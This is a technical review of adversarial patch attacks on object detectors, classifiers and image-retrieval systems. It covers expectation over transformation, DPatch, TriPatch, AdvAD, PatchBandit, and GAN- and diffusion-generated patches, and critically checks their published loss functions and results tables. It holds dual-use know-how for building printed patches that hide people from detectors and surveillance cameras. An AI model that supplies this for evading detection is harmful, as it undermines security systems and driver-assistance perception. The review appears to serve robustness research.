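The random changes in the first step of the loop come from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Earlier adversarial images often stopped working after a slight rotation or a change of viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues therefore optimised the average result over a whole range T of transformations, a method they called expectation over transformation (EOT). For an image x, an altered version x′ and a wrong label y that the classifier should give, they maximised

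E over t from T of [log P(y | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here t is one random transformation, E is the average over all of them, and d measures how visible the alteration is. A patch does not have to be invisible, so patch attacks usually leave out d and minimise the average detector loss over random pictures and transformations. The attacker cannot compute this average exactly, so they draw new random transformations at every step and use the gradient for those.

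Suppose one patch lowers the detector's score for a person to 0.1 when the patch is upright but only to 0.7 when it is tilted, and another lowers the score to 0.3 in both positions. Optimising on upright patches alone would select the first. If both positions are equally likely, the average scores are 0.4 and 0.3, so EOT selects the second, which hides the person in both positions at a detection threshold of 0.5.

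Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images for a classifier and tested each under 1,000 random rotations, shifts, and changes of size, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of the tests. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a stronger alteration. Optimisation prepares a patch only for the range the attacker chose, which at best approximates what printers and cameras do. Thys and colleagues kept the patch's position on the body fixed during optimisation, and most of their failures in the test pictures came from patches away from the person's centre.

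### Beside the object or on it

In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) introduced the first patch designed for detectors. It was a square of 40 × 40 pixels in the top left corner of the picture, and it did not touch the objects it was meant to hide. They wanted the detector to report the patch and ignore everything else, so they replaced the correct answers with a single box around the patch, then adjusted the patch's pixels until the detector's output matched.

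A DPatch labelled "tv" lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1% to 0.98% on Pascal VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes. Liu and colleagues report that a patch with no chosen class lowered YOLO's mAP from 65.7% to 0%, but the results they list for the 20 classes average 3.4%. They also report that patches transferred almost completely between the two detectors. A patch made on YOLO lowered Faster R-CNN to 1.72%, and one made on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLO to 0.02%.

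Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that Liu and colleagues did not limit the patch's pixel values to the range from black to full brightness. No real image could contain such a patch, so the transfer results are also weak evidence about real images. Lee and Kolter repeated the attack on YOLOv3 with and without the limit and compared it with their own method.

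| Patch on YOLOv3 | mAP at threshold 0.001 | mAP at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, pixels unlimited | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| DPatch, pixels limited | 39.6 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, pixels limited | 13.8 | 7.2 |

The limited patches also had to work at random positions, sizes and angles, whereas the unlimited ones stayed in the corner at a fixed size. So the pixel limit doesn't explain the whole difference between the two DPatch rows.

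Lee and Kolter kept the correct boxes as targets and adjusted the patch to increase the detector's ordinary training loss on them, which rises with every object the detector misses. They suspect that DPatch did worse because a detector can match DPatch's single target box by recognising the patch, and still reporting the other objects adds little to the loss.

Thys and colleagues, also in 2019, placed the patch on the person. Such a patch scales with the person in the image, but it hides only the person carrying it. A patch placed beside objects can hide several of them without anyone touching them, though its effect weakens with distance. In Lee and Kolter's webcam test, a patch at the side of the scene had to be larger to hide distant objects, and it failed to hide objects that the detector recognised with high confidence. The two studies used different detectors and measures, so their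 scores do not show which placement is more effective.

Shrestha and colleagues tested patches against YOLOv5 on drone pictures, using a random patch as a control to measure the effect of covering the object. For cars, AP was 0.87 without a patch, 0.70 with a random patch and 0.27 with the optimised patch, so the optimised pattern caused most of the loss. For trucks, AP was 0.46, 0.14 and 0.03 respectively, so covering the truck with a random pattern was enough to cause most of the loss.

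### TriPatch and its suppression loss

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that an attack on one score leaves the rest of the detector free to compensate. Their method, TriPatch, adds a loss on box position and another on non-maximum suppression:

L = λ₁ L_det + λ₂ L_iou + λ₃ L_nms + λ₄ L_app.

L_det is the average confidence c of all "person" boxes above a minimum score. L_iou is the average of IoU × c over all pairs of such a box and a real person's box, so it falls if a box moves off the person or loses confidence. L_app keeps the patch at medium brightness, with some contrast and smooth transitions. The suppression loss covers all pairs of boxes i and j among the K highest-scoring ones:

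L_nms = average of ln(1 + exp(IoU(i, j) − τ)) × cᵢ × cⱼ,

where τ is the overlap limit above which non-maximum suppression deletes the weaker box.

Minimising this term makes the boxes less likely to suppress each other, although Yan and colleagues say it does the opposite. For two boxes with a confidence of 0.8 each and a limit τ of 0.5, the loss is 0.58 if their IoU is 0.9 and 0.33 if it is 0.1. Non-maximum suppression deletes one box in the first case and neither in the second. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the boxes apart, so more of them survive. More overlap would not hide the person either, because non-maximum suppression always keeps the highest-scoring box.

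The term can still help the attack by lowering confidence. If both scores in the example fall from 0.8 to 0.4 at an IoU of 0.9, the loss drops from 0.58 to 0.15. Scattered boxes also lower mAP because they count as false detections. Yan and colleagues found that removing any one of the three losses weakened the attack on YOLOv5, but they measured this in mAP, so the result doesn't establish whether the suppression loss hid more people or only produced more false boxes.

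The table gives mAP on the Inria pictures. As in Thys and colleagues' tests, each detector's detections on the unpatched pictures count as correct, so its mAP without a patch is 100.

| Attacked detector | Patch made on the same detector | Patches made on the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 12.0 | 9.4 to 14.8 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 2.2 | 4.8 to 9.7 |
| YOLOv4 | 18.9 | 21.6 to 37.2 |
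| YOLOv5 | 6.2 | 5.0 to 10.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 7.4 | 12.4 to 20.7 |
| YOLOv9 | 7.0 | 14.8 to 25.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.4 | 32.2 to 44.3 |

The original text and table headings disagree on which axis shows the attacked detector. The values in the last column follow the text. Under the headings, a patch made on YOLOv2 would lower Faster R-CNN to 1.2, while a patch made on Faster R-CNN itself would lower it only to 28.4, which is hard to believe. Yan and colleagues compare TriPatch with five other attacks but not with a control patch.

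### AdvAD and optimisation on two detectors

A patch made on one detector may exploit peculiarities that others do not share. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, therefore optimise a single patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. Their method, AdvAD, multiplies the average object confidence by a classification loss, adds total variation, and minimises a weighted sum over the detectors:

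L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂.

The weights start out equal and change at every step according to

new αₘ = αₘ − η × ∂L/∂αₘ,

after which the method rescales them. The derivative of L with respect to αₘ is simply Lₘ, so the detector with the larger loss loses more weight. With losses of 0.8 and 0.2 and a step size η of 0.1, equal weights of 0.5 become 0.47 and 0.53. This stops a detector with a large loss from dominating, as Zhu and colleagues intend, but it also moves effort away from the detector that the patch has not yet fooled. The rule made little difference in practice. Without it, mAP was at most 0.4 points higher on any of the three detectors they tested.

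The smoothness term, total variation, mattered more. It made the patch both smoother and more effective against Faster R-CNN, whose mAP under attack was 29.3 with the term and 37.8 without it. For the other two detectors, mAP changed by less than 1.5 points.

Zhu and colleagues also tried other combinations of detectors, which shows how a patch performs on the detector left out. The third detector is SSD, an older one-stage design. The table gives mAP on COCO, a large benchmark of everyday scenes, and marks the detectors not used in the optimisation.

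| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| White control patch | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Earlier method, made on YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6 (unseen) | 37.5 (unseen) |
| AdvAD, made on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 (unseen) |
| AdvAD, made on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 (unseen) | 21.0 |
| AdvAD, made on Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2 (unseen) | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| AdvAD, made on all three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

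All the optimised patches did much more damage than the white one, including on unseen detectors. Optimising on a second detector helped only in some cases. The main AdvAD patch lowered SSD's score by 5.4 points more than the earlier method did, but the patch made on YOLOv5 and SSD was no better against Faster R-CNN than the one made on YOLOv5 alone. All three detectors are fairly old, so the results do not show whether the method works on current ones.

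### PatchBandit and the cost of working without gradients

PatchBandit, the black-box attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, uses only the boxes, classes and scores that a detector returns. It makes a new patch for each image and searches for its position, pixels and size together.

The method divides the image into a grid of possible patch positions and describes each by a few features, such as its closeness to an object, its amount of texture and whether it touches the border. It then chooses a position by Thompson sampling. For each feature, it keeps an estimate of how much that feature contributes to success, with a margin of uncertainty. At each step, it draws random values from within those margins and picks the position that scores best under them. It therefore returns often to promising positions but still tries uncertain ones.

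PatchBandit optimises the patch's pixels with natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimate a gradient from the detector's scores. It adds different random noise to several copies of the patch, submits each copy to the detector, and moves the patch towards the noise patterns that lowered the score most. If the score stops improving for a set number of steps, PatchBandit enlarges the patch to the next size. The search ends when the result meets the strict success rule or the query budget runs out.

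| | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict success rate | 77.5% | 89.7% | 59.1% |
| Median patch area, share of image | 8.3% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Median queries, main results | 1,079 | 177 | 290 |
| Median queries, comparison of patch sizes | 49 | 8 | 290 |

A patch of 120 × 120 pixels covers 8.3% of a 416 × 416 image. The query counts for YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN differ by a factor of about 22 between the two sets of results, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues do not explain why. The smaller numbers may be counts of search steps, each of which submits many copies of the patch. If so, the 290 for YOLOS may also be steps, which would mean more than 6,000 queries.

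MohajerAnsari and colleagues compare their 49 queries with some 110,000 for an earlier black-box attack and conclude that theirs needs over a thousand times fewer. If 1,079 queries are counted instead, the factor is about 100. The earlier attack also produced a universal patch, so it needs its queries only once, whereas PatchBandit must run a new search for every image.

The confidence drop of 0.075 reported for Faster R-CNN also cannot be right as labelled, because the strict rule requires the score to fall by at least 0.25 for a success, and the success rate is 89.7%.

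The position search adds little. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues replaced the feature-based choice with a simpler rule, the attack still succeeded in 78.9% of cases on YOLOv5, 89.6% on Faster R-CNN and 61.3% on YOLOS. Size mattered more, as patches fixed at 80 × 80 pixels succeeded in only 48.2% of cases on YOLOv5 and 36.0% on YOLOS. The digital tests, like the printed one, include no control patch, even though the search can place the patch directly on the object and enlarge it. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also did not test the finished patches on a second detector.

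### Patches on detectors they were not made for

Early results conflict on whether a patch made on one detector also works on another. Wu and colleagues found that patches made on YOLO worked well on Faster R-CNN, while patches made on Faster R-CNN had little effect on YOLO. Thys and colleagues found that their YOLOv2 patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), patches made on YOLOv2 to hide a car failed completely on two detectors from the R-CNN family. They succeeded in 10.5% to 13.8% of cases on the closely related YOLOv3, mostly from certain viewing angles.

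In the broadest of these tests, Bayer and colleagues (2024) made ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tried all 280 on every detector. Within a family, larger models usually produced patches that transferred better. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models produced the most transferable patches and were also among the hardest to fool with patches from other families. Patches made on YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred poorly. All the detectors were unusually sensitive to a plain patch of medium grey, possibly because training software fills empty parts of images with that shade. A control should therefore include more than one grey.

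Results from 2026 extend this to newer YOLO versions. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), patches made of flat polygons in camouflage colours lowered AP by about 0.37 on average across several YOLO designs, compared with unoptimised reference patterns. Bayer and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv10 to resist one patch, then optimised a second patch on the resulting model. In the simplest version of the experiment, the second patch reduced the detection performance of 21 ordinary models from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 clearly more than the first did.

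Patches made on old detectors do much worse. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) put patterns made on YOLOv2 onto the clothes of computer-generated pedestrians, viewed from above as if by a roadside camera. They compared their method with seven published ones, including AdvReal, which simulates folds in the cloth. The table gives the remaining recall for the smallest models of three newer YOLO versions.

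| Pattern made on YOLOv2 | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier patterns | 92.0 to 98.3% | 92.8 to 97.7% | 94.7 to 98.3% |
| AdvReal | 82.9% | 85.9% | 92.6% |
| AdvSerial | 63.8% | 67.1% | 92.4% |

The six earlier patterns were almost useless against all three models, and even AdvSerial had little effect on YOLOv12n. The comparison doesn't report recall for plain clothes on these models, so the patterns may not have caused all of the remaining loss of recall. A claim that a patch defeats "YOLO" therefore needs to state the model's version and size, and the detector the attacker used to make the patch.

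Huang and colleagues also report conflicting results for Faster R-CNN. In one test, their YOLOv2 pattern hid pedestrians from the detector in 79.2% of cases. In another, patterns made on YOLO models succeeded in only 3.8% to 29.9% of cases. White, grey and random control patterns succeeded in about 6%, so the weakest YOLO pattern was no better than a control.

Evidence on transformer detectors is mixed as well. In Huang and colleagues' tests, patterns made on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector from 2020, hid people from YOLO models in about 74% of cases, while patterns made on YOLO models hid people from Deformable DETR in 16% to 62%. Bayer and colleagues found in 2024 that patches made on RT-DETR transferred poorly, and that RT-DETR resisted patches made on YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 better than other detectors did. But patches made on most other detector families worked better against RT-DETR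 than patches made on RT-DETR itself, so testing a detector only with patches made on it can make it look safer than it is.

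## Generating patches with GANs

A patch optimised pixel by pixel usually ends up as a garish, chaotic pattern that people notice at once. To make patches that look like ordinary pictures, many researchers have used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the input vector, into an image. The discriminator D receives an image and estimates the probability that it is real rather than generated. The two networks train with opposed losses:

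min over G, max over D of E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image and E is the average over many examples. Suppose the discriminator gives a real photograph 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The sum is then ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until its image also gets 0.5, the sum falls to −0.80. Training the discriminator raises the sum and training the generator lowers it, so the generated images gradually become harder to tell from real ones.

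An attacker can add an attack loss to the GAN's training so that the generator learns to produce patches that are both realistic and adversarial. Alternatively, the attacker can keep a trained generator fixed and search for an input vector that produces a patch that fools the detector.

### Training the generator with an attack loss

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, trained a generator, PS-GAN, to attack image classifiers. (They are not the team behind DPatch.) Their main target was a classifier of traffic signs. Scrawls are common on real signs, so they wanted patches that look like scrawls. The generator receives a seed patch δ, which is a doodle from a public collection, and returns an altered version G(δ). The patch measures 16 × 16 pixels in a 128 × 128 image, about 1.6% of the area. Training minimises

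L_GAN + λ L_patch + γ L_adv

over the generator, while the discriminator maximises L_GAN. L_GAN is the GAN loss above, with the patched image in place of the generated one. L_patch is the average distance between G(δ) and δ, so it keeps the patch close to the doodle. L_adv is the average logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Each round of training has three steps:

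1. generate a patch from every doodle in a small batch, and paste each patch onto every image in another batch;
2. update the discriminator, usually several times, to distinguish the patched images from the clean ones;
3. update the generator once to lower the whole loss.

A separate network determines where the patch goes. It uses Grad-CAM, which estimates from gradients how much each region of an image contributes to a class score, and places the patch where the contribution is largest.

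The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The unaltered seed patch is the control, and LaVAN is an earlier attack that optimises pixels directly.

| Patch | Traffic signs | Photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 87.6 |
| Unaltered seed patch | 85.6 | 67.6 |
| PS-GAN, strict limit on changes | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| PS-GAN, loose limit | 1.5 | 4.7 |
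| Brown and colleagues' method | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| LaVAN | 3.1 | 4.7 |

With the strict limit, PS-GAN was weaker than both older methods. It matched or beat them only with the loose limit, when its patches no longer looked like doodles. On the photographs, the unaltered seed patch alone lowered accuracy by 20 points. In a physical test, printed patches on a real speed-limit sign lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 17.2% over 64 photographs. The test compared the patched sign only with the bare sign, so it doesn't show how much of the drop an unaltered seed patch would have caused.

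The main benefit is speed. A trained PS-GAN produces a patch in about 0.1 seconds without access to the target model, while the two older methods need over a minute. These times exclude training the generator, which must be repeated for a new target and can be unstable. The supplementary material lists several measures to stabilise it, including a penalty on the discriminator's gradients and two kinds of normalisation. The attacker can choose the seed patch, but the result may still look artificial. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) criticises PS-GAN's patches as less realistic than real scrawls. AP-GAN, an attack on image retrieval, also trains its generator with an attack loss.

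### Searching a finished generator

In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) used generators that other researchers had already trained. Most of their patches came from BigGAN, which generates pictures of a chosen class, such as "dog", from 120 random numbers. A patch of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 colour values, so adjusting BigGAN's random numbers involves about 400 times fewer values than optimising the pixels directly.

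The objective is

min over z of L_det(G(z)) + 0.1 × L_tv(G(z)).

L_det is the detector loss, here the highest product of objectness and "person" score in each picture, and L_tv is the total variation. The attack repeats five steps:

1. generate a picture from the current input vector, which starts out random;
2. paste the picture onto the clothing of every person the detector finds in a set of training photographs;
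3. run the detector and calculate the loss;
4. follow the gradient back through the detector and the generator to the input vector, and adjust the vector while the generator's parameters stay fixed;
5. clip every number in the vector to the range from −τ to τ.

The last step helps keep the patch looking natural. During training, BigGAN's input vectors contained numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, which rarely fall below −3 or above 3. Vectors far outside that range tend to produce unrealistic pictures, so a smaller τ gives a more natural patch but leaves the attack fewer vectors to search. Hu and colleagues normally set τ to 50, which is a very loose limit.

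This approach avoids training a GAN and lets the attacker choose a subject, but the subject affects the strength of the attack. As in Thys and colleagues' tests, mAP without a patch was 100% by definition. Against YOLOv4-tiny, a dog patch lowered mAP to 8.7% and a peacock patch lowered it to 25.2%. Three anime-face patches from another generator, StyleGAN2, lowered it to between 34% and 40%.

The small search space also makes it harder to create a patch that works under changing conditions. When Hu and colleagues tested a patch under random rotation, shifts, creases, blur and partial covering together, mAP was 63.4%. Optimising the patch under the same changes lowered mAP only to 60.4%. They suspect that the generator may be unable to produce an image that withstands all these changes. Expectation over transformation, which works well for freely optimised patterns, may therefore be less effective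 with a fixed generator.

The patches also have to be large to work. AP for people was 5.9% with a patch scale of 0.25 relative to the person, 36.8% at 0.15 and 74.6% at 0.1. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* objects that such patches cover almost half of a T-shirt.

Hu and colleagues printed a 40 × 30 cm patch on a T-shirt and filmed the wearer beside a person in an ordinary shirt, about two metres from the camera. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt. It detected the person wearing the patch in 24% to 38% of cases in three indoor settings and in 43% to 44% outdoors. The researchers did not film a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog, so the test does not show how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern.

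### Both approaches on YOLOv3

Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, tried both approaches on YOLOv3 with pictures from COCO. They placed a single patch at a fixed position and tried to hide every object in the picture, including those the patch did not touch. This was a harder task than that of Hu and colleagues, who covered part of each person with a patch.

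The patches came from two generators, DCGAN and BigGAN. DCGAN is small and was trained for the study on 1,385 photographs of flowers. BigGAN was already trained, and its class was set to "daisy". Training with an attack loss was tried only on DCGAN, because training BigGAN takes too much computing power.

The first experiments used one street scene with cyclists and cars. An ordinary 80 × 80 pixel patch, optimised without a GAN, removed every bounding box. Training DCGAN with an attack loss was less successful. When only the GAN loss updated the generator, the patches were distorted and had no effect on nearby objects. Updating the generator a second time in each round, with the detector's loss, produced recognisable flowers. The detector then missed the cyclist under the patch but still detected the cars beside it, with confidence scores of 0.57 and 0.68. A third variant hid more objects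 but no longer produced flowers.

Searching the fixed generators also produced patches that hid some neighbouring objects, but the patches grew darker as the search went on, and the BigGAN daisy turned completely black. Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and noise during the search solved this. The resulting BigGAN patch looked like a daisy in a field and removed several boxes around it.

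Pavlitskaya and colleagues then made universal patches on 1,101 pictures and tested them on 45 others. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Patch | mAP | AP for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 80.3 |
| Black square | 4.2 | 55.2 |
| Optimised without a GAN | 3.4 | 28.4 |
| DCGAN trained with an attack loss | 3.9 | 46.0 |
| Fixed DCGAN, random changes | 3.8 | 41.2 |
| Fixed BigGAN, random changes (two patches) | 4.4 and 4.1 | 39.3 and 32.0 |
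| Fixed BigGAN, random shifts of the input vector | 3.8 | 41.8 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 3.8 | 40.4 |

A black square alone lowers mAP from 43.8 to 4.2, so mAP is almost useless for judging the patches. AP for people is more informative. The black square lowers it by 25 points, the GAN patches lower it by 9 to 23 points more than the square does, and the patch optimised without a GAN lowers it by 27 points more than the square.

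Pavlitskaya and colleagues rank the BigGAN patches as the weakest, but the differences are only a few tenths of a point in mAP. Measured by AP for people, one BigGAN patch was the strongest of all the natural-looking patches. The BigGAN patches also had four times the area of the DCGAN patches during training (128 × 128 pixels versus 64 × 64). The fairest comparison of the two approaches is therefore between the two DCGAN patches. AP was 41.2 with the patch found by searching the fixed generator and 46.0 with the patch made by training with an attack loss, a small difference for a test on 45 pictures.

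### Searching without gradients

Hu and colleagues' method needs full access to the detector to calculate gradients. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) presents a black-box version that needs only the detector's boxes and confidence scores. It uses the same kind of evolution strategy as PatchBandit but varies the GAN's input vector instead of the pixels, testing 50 to 110 variants at each step. An extra loss from an image classifier keeps the picture recognisable as its class.

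The table compares the methods on Inria pictures that show one person. It gives the lowest mAP each method reached, in per cent; without a patch, the mAP is 100.

| Black-box method | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy on the input vector | 23.2 | 16.3 |
| Random search of the input vector | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| Square Attack, on pixels | 55.6 | 53.6 |
| Evolution strategy on pixels | 77.7 | 77.9 |
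| Random search of pixels | 79.6 | 79.6 |

The evolution strategy did little better than random search when it optimized pixels directly, but far better when it optimized BigGAN's input vector. Although a generator restricts an attacker who has gradients, it can help one who doesn't, because a few dozen tests give a much better estimate of which way to change 120 numbers than tens of thousands of pixel values.

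Accounts differ on whether these patches work in print. In *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning*, an overview of their own group's research, Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues (2023) write that printed patches concealed people in real-world tests. An early version of *Patch of Invisibility* makes the same claim and supports it with a few photographs in bright and dim light, but reports no number of attempts, success rate or printed control. A later version extends the digital tests to five detectors and describes real-world testing as future work. Some photographs therefore show the printed patches working, but there is no measurement of how often they do.

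### From GANs to diffusion models

Diffusion models have since overtaken GANs in general image generation, and patch researchers have started using them too. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise, it can generate a new picture by removing noise step by step, often guided by a text description. It also avoids mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of picture.

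Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, describe their method as the first to make natural-looking patches for detectors with a diffusion model. They generate an initial picture x₀ with Stable Diffusion from a description such as "dog". In every round they mix it with noise,

xₜ = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a is 1 for the clean picture and approaches 0 for pure noise. The model then removes the noise in three steps under the same description. They paste the result onto people, run the detector, and use the gradient to update the picture. The amount of noise matters. With too little, the patches resembled those of Hu and colleagues, and with too much, the gradient vanished. About half the full noise schedule worked best.

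When printed on T-shirts, the diffusion patch reduced the detector's mAP to 21% in one scene and 27% in another, compared with 25% and 33% for Hu and colleagues' patch.

*Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) and *AdvLogo* (2024) also attack detectors with diffusion models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes *AdvLogo* and three other attacks on detectors such as YOLO, Faster R-CNN and DETR. The four attacks differ mainly in what they alter. One perturbs the diffusion model's compressed version of the image and applies random transformations so that the patch survives printing. *AdvLogo* changes the image's frequencies at the last denoising step. BadPatch starts from a picture in a style the user chooses and modifies only a masked part of it. The fourth alters the whole image instead of a patch.

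GANs are no longer the obvious choice for natural-looking patches, but researchers still use them. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) proposes a new conditional GAN for patches and argues that earlier ones gave the attacker too little control over what the picture shows. It is unclear whether GANs or diffusion models are now more common, since a survey of diffusion models doesn't measure how many researchers still use GANs. Attackers with little computing power or no access to the target model's gradients may also prefer GANs because they generate an image in one pass from a short input vector.

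### What a natural appearance costs and gains

Some researchers, including Liu and colleagues (PS-GAN) and Pavlitskaya and colleagues, judged the appearance of their patches by eye. Lin and colleagues also measured the similarity between the embeddings of the initial and final pictures, but this shows only how much the picture changed. Several teams surveyed people, and the table shows four of these surveys. One of the four comes from *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020), which trains a chain of GANs to blend the patch into its background, first in coarse outline and then in finer detail. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021) uses the same design.

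| Survey | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* | 102 | Say whether an image contains a patch | Yes for 94% of images with Brown and colleagues' patch, 90% with PS-GAN's, 37% with the new patch, 12% without any |
| Hu and colleagues | 24 | Vote for patches that look natural | 8% for a patch by Thys and colleagues, 67% and 75% for two of their own |
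| Lin and colleagues | 114 | Rate patches as natural or unnatural | 3% natural for Thys and colleagues, 14% for Hu and colleagues, 69% for their own, 100% for real images |
| *Patch of Invisibility* | 40 | Rate naturalness from 1 to 7, converted to a percentage | 15% and 60% for two earlier methods, 72% for its own |

All four teams found their own patches the most natural, but a method's scores can differ widely between surveys. Hu and colleagues' patches scored 67% and 75% in their own survey but 14% in Lin and colleagues'. Scores depend heavily on which examples a team picks. In the survey for *Patch of Invisibility*, three patches made by the same earlier method scored 25%, 54% and 100%.

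The surveys also measure different things. People may notice a large picture of a dog on a T-shirt without finding it suspicious, but a patch that imitates the background works only if they overlook it. None of the four surveys tested whether a guard or passer-by would find someone wearing a patch suspicious.

The loss in attack strength is easier to measure, because Hu and colleagues tested on the same Inria images as Lin and colleagues. The table gives the remaining mAP in per cent. Thys and colleagues made their patch on YOLOv2 alone, while each GAN or diffusion patch was made on the detector it attacks.

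| Attacked detector | Grey control | Thys and colleagues, no limit on appearance | Hu and colleagues, GAN | Lin and colleagues, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7 | 2.1 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2 | 22.5 | 34.9 | 28.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5 | 12.9 | 22.6 | 14.5 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 37.8 |

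The natural-looking GAN patches did far more damage than the grey control. They were weaker than Thys and colleagues' conspicuous patch, leaving mAP 1 to 12 points higher, even though they had the advantage of being made on the detector they attacked. The gap widened to 13 to 38 points when Hu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch was tested without that advantage, on the other five detectors.

Lin and colleagues' diffusion patches were slightly stronger than Hu and colleagues' GAN patches on every detector in the table, but they did not transfer better. Averaged over nine detectors, mAP was 38.4% with a diffusion patch made on YOLOv4-tiny, 37.0% with the GAN patch made on the same detector, 19.9% with Thys and colleagues' patch, and 66.2% with an unoptimised generated picture.

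Hu and colleagues consider the trade-off between naturalness and attack strength inevitable. They argue that a detector trained on many photographs has learned to ignore most natural variation, so a patch becomes weaker as it resembles what the detector has already seen more closely. They made five patches with input vectors of different sizes and asked ten people to rank them by naturalness, and the less natural patches were stronger. But the size of the trade-off depends on the method. When Lin and colleagues dropped the text description during optimisation, the patch lost its natural look, yet mAP only fell from 8.5% to 8.2%.

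A natural appearance can also help a patch against automatic defences. Lin and colleagues tested patches on YOLOv2 with Segment and Complete, a defence that finds patches in an image and removes them before detection. The defence raised mAP under Thys and colleagues' patch from 2.7% to 24.5%, but mAP under Lin and colleagues' own diffusion patch was 11.6% with the defence in place, so the natural-looking patch was the stronger of the two. Lin and colleagues suggest that the defence missed their patch because it was trained only on noisy patterns.

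## AP-GAN and the attack on image retrieval

*AP-GAN* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a GAN to make patches against image retrieval. The team published it in *GeoInformatica*, a journal on geographic computing, because they had city surveillance in mind. They describe their study as the first on patches against image retrieval, although advPattern, a printed attack on person re-ID, came before it. The team's earlier attack, UAA-GAN, adds a faint perturbation to the whole query (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN*). AP-GAN keeps most of that design but confines the change to one region.

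AP-GAN generates a separate patch for each query image. Its generator takes the image and returns a pattern of the same size, and a mask then cuts the patch out of that pattern.

### A loss without labels

A retrieval network has no class score for an attacker to lower, and landmark collections often have no class labels.

One workaround is to invent labels. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* grouped training images by their embeddings, trained a classifier to predict each image's group, and optimised a whole-image perturbation against that classifier. It compared this perturbation with one optimised to reverse the retrieval ranking. Against ResNet101 with GeM pooling, the label-based perturbation cut retrieval scores by 24% on average, while the ranking-based one cut them by 68%. Against VGG16 with maximum pooling, the figures were 62% and 68%.

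AP-GAN uses no labels, real or invented. It reverses the triplet loss, which normally trains a retrieval network to place matching images closer together than non-matching ones. For a query x and its patched version x′, the attack loss is

L_attack = max(d(x, x_far) + α − d(x, x′), 0),

where d is the distance between two embeddings, x_far is the image in the training batch that lies farthest from x, and α is a margin, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. The loss reaches zero only when the patched query is farther from the original than x_far is, by at least the margin.

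Suppose the farthest image in the batch is at distance 0.8. If the patch has moved the query by 0.5, the loss is 0.8 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.3. If it has moved the query by 1.5, the loss falls to 0.3, and at 1.8 or more the loss is zero.

Only the last distance depends on the patch. While the loss is above zero, its gradient pushes the patched query away from the original, and x_far only determines when the pushing stops. Embeddings of length one can be at most 2 apart, so the loss may never reach zero. For example, if x_far is at a distance of 1.2, the patched query would have to be 2.2 from the original.

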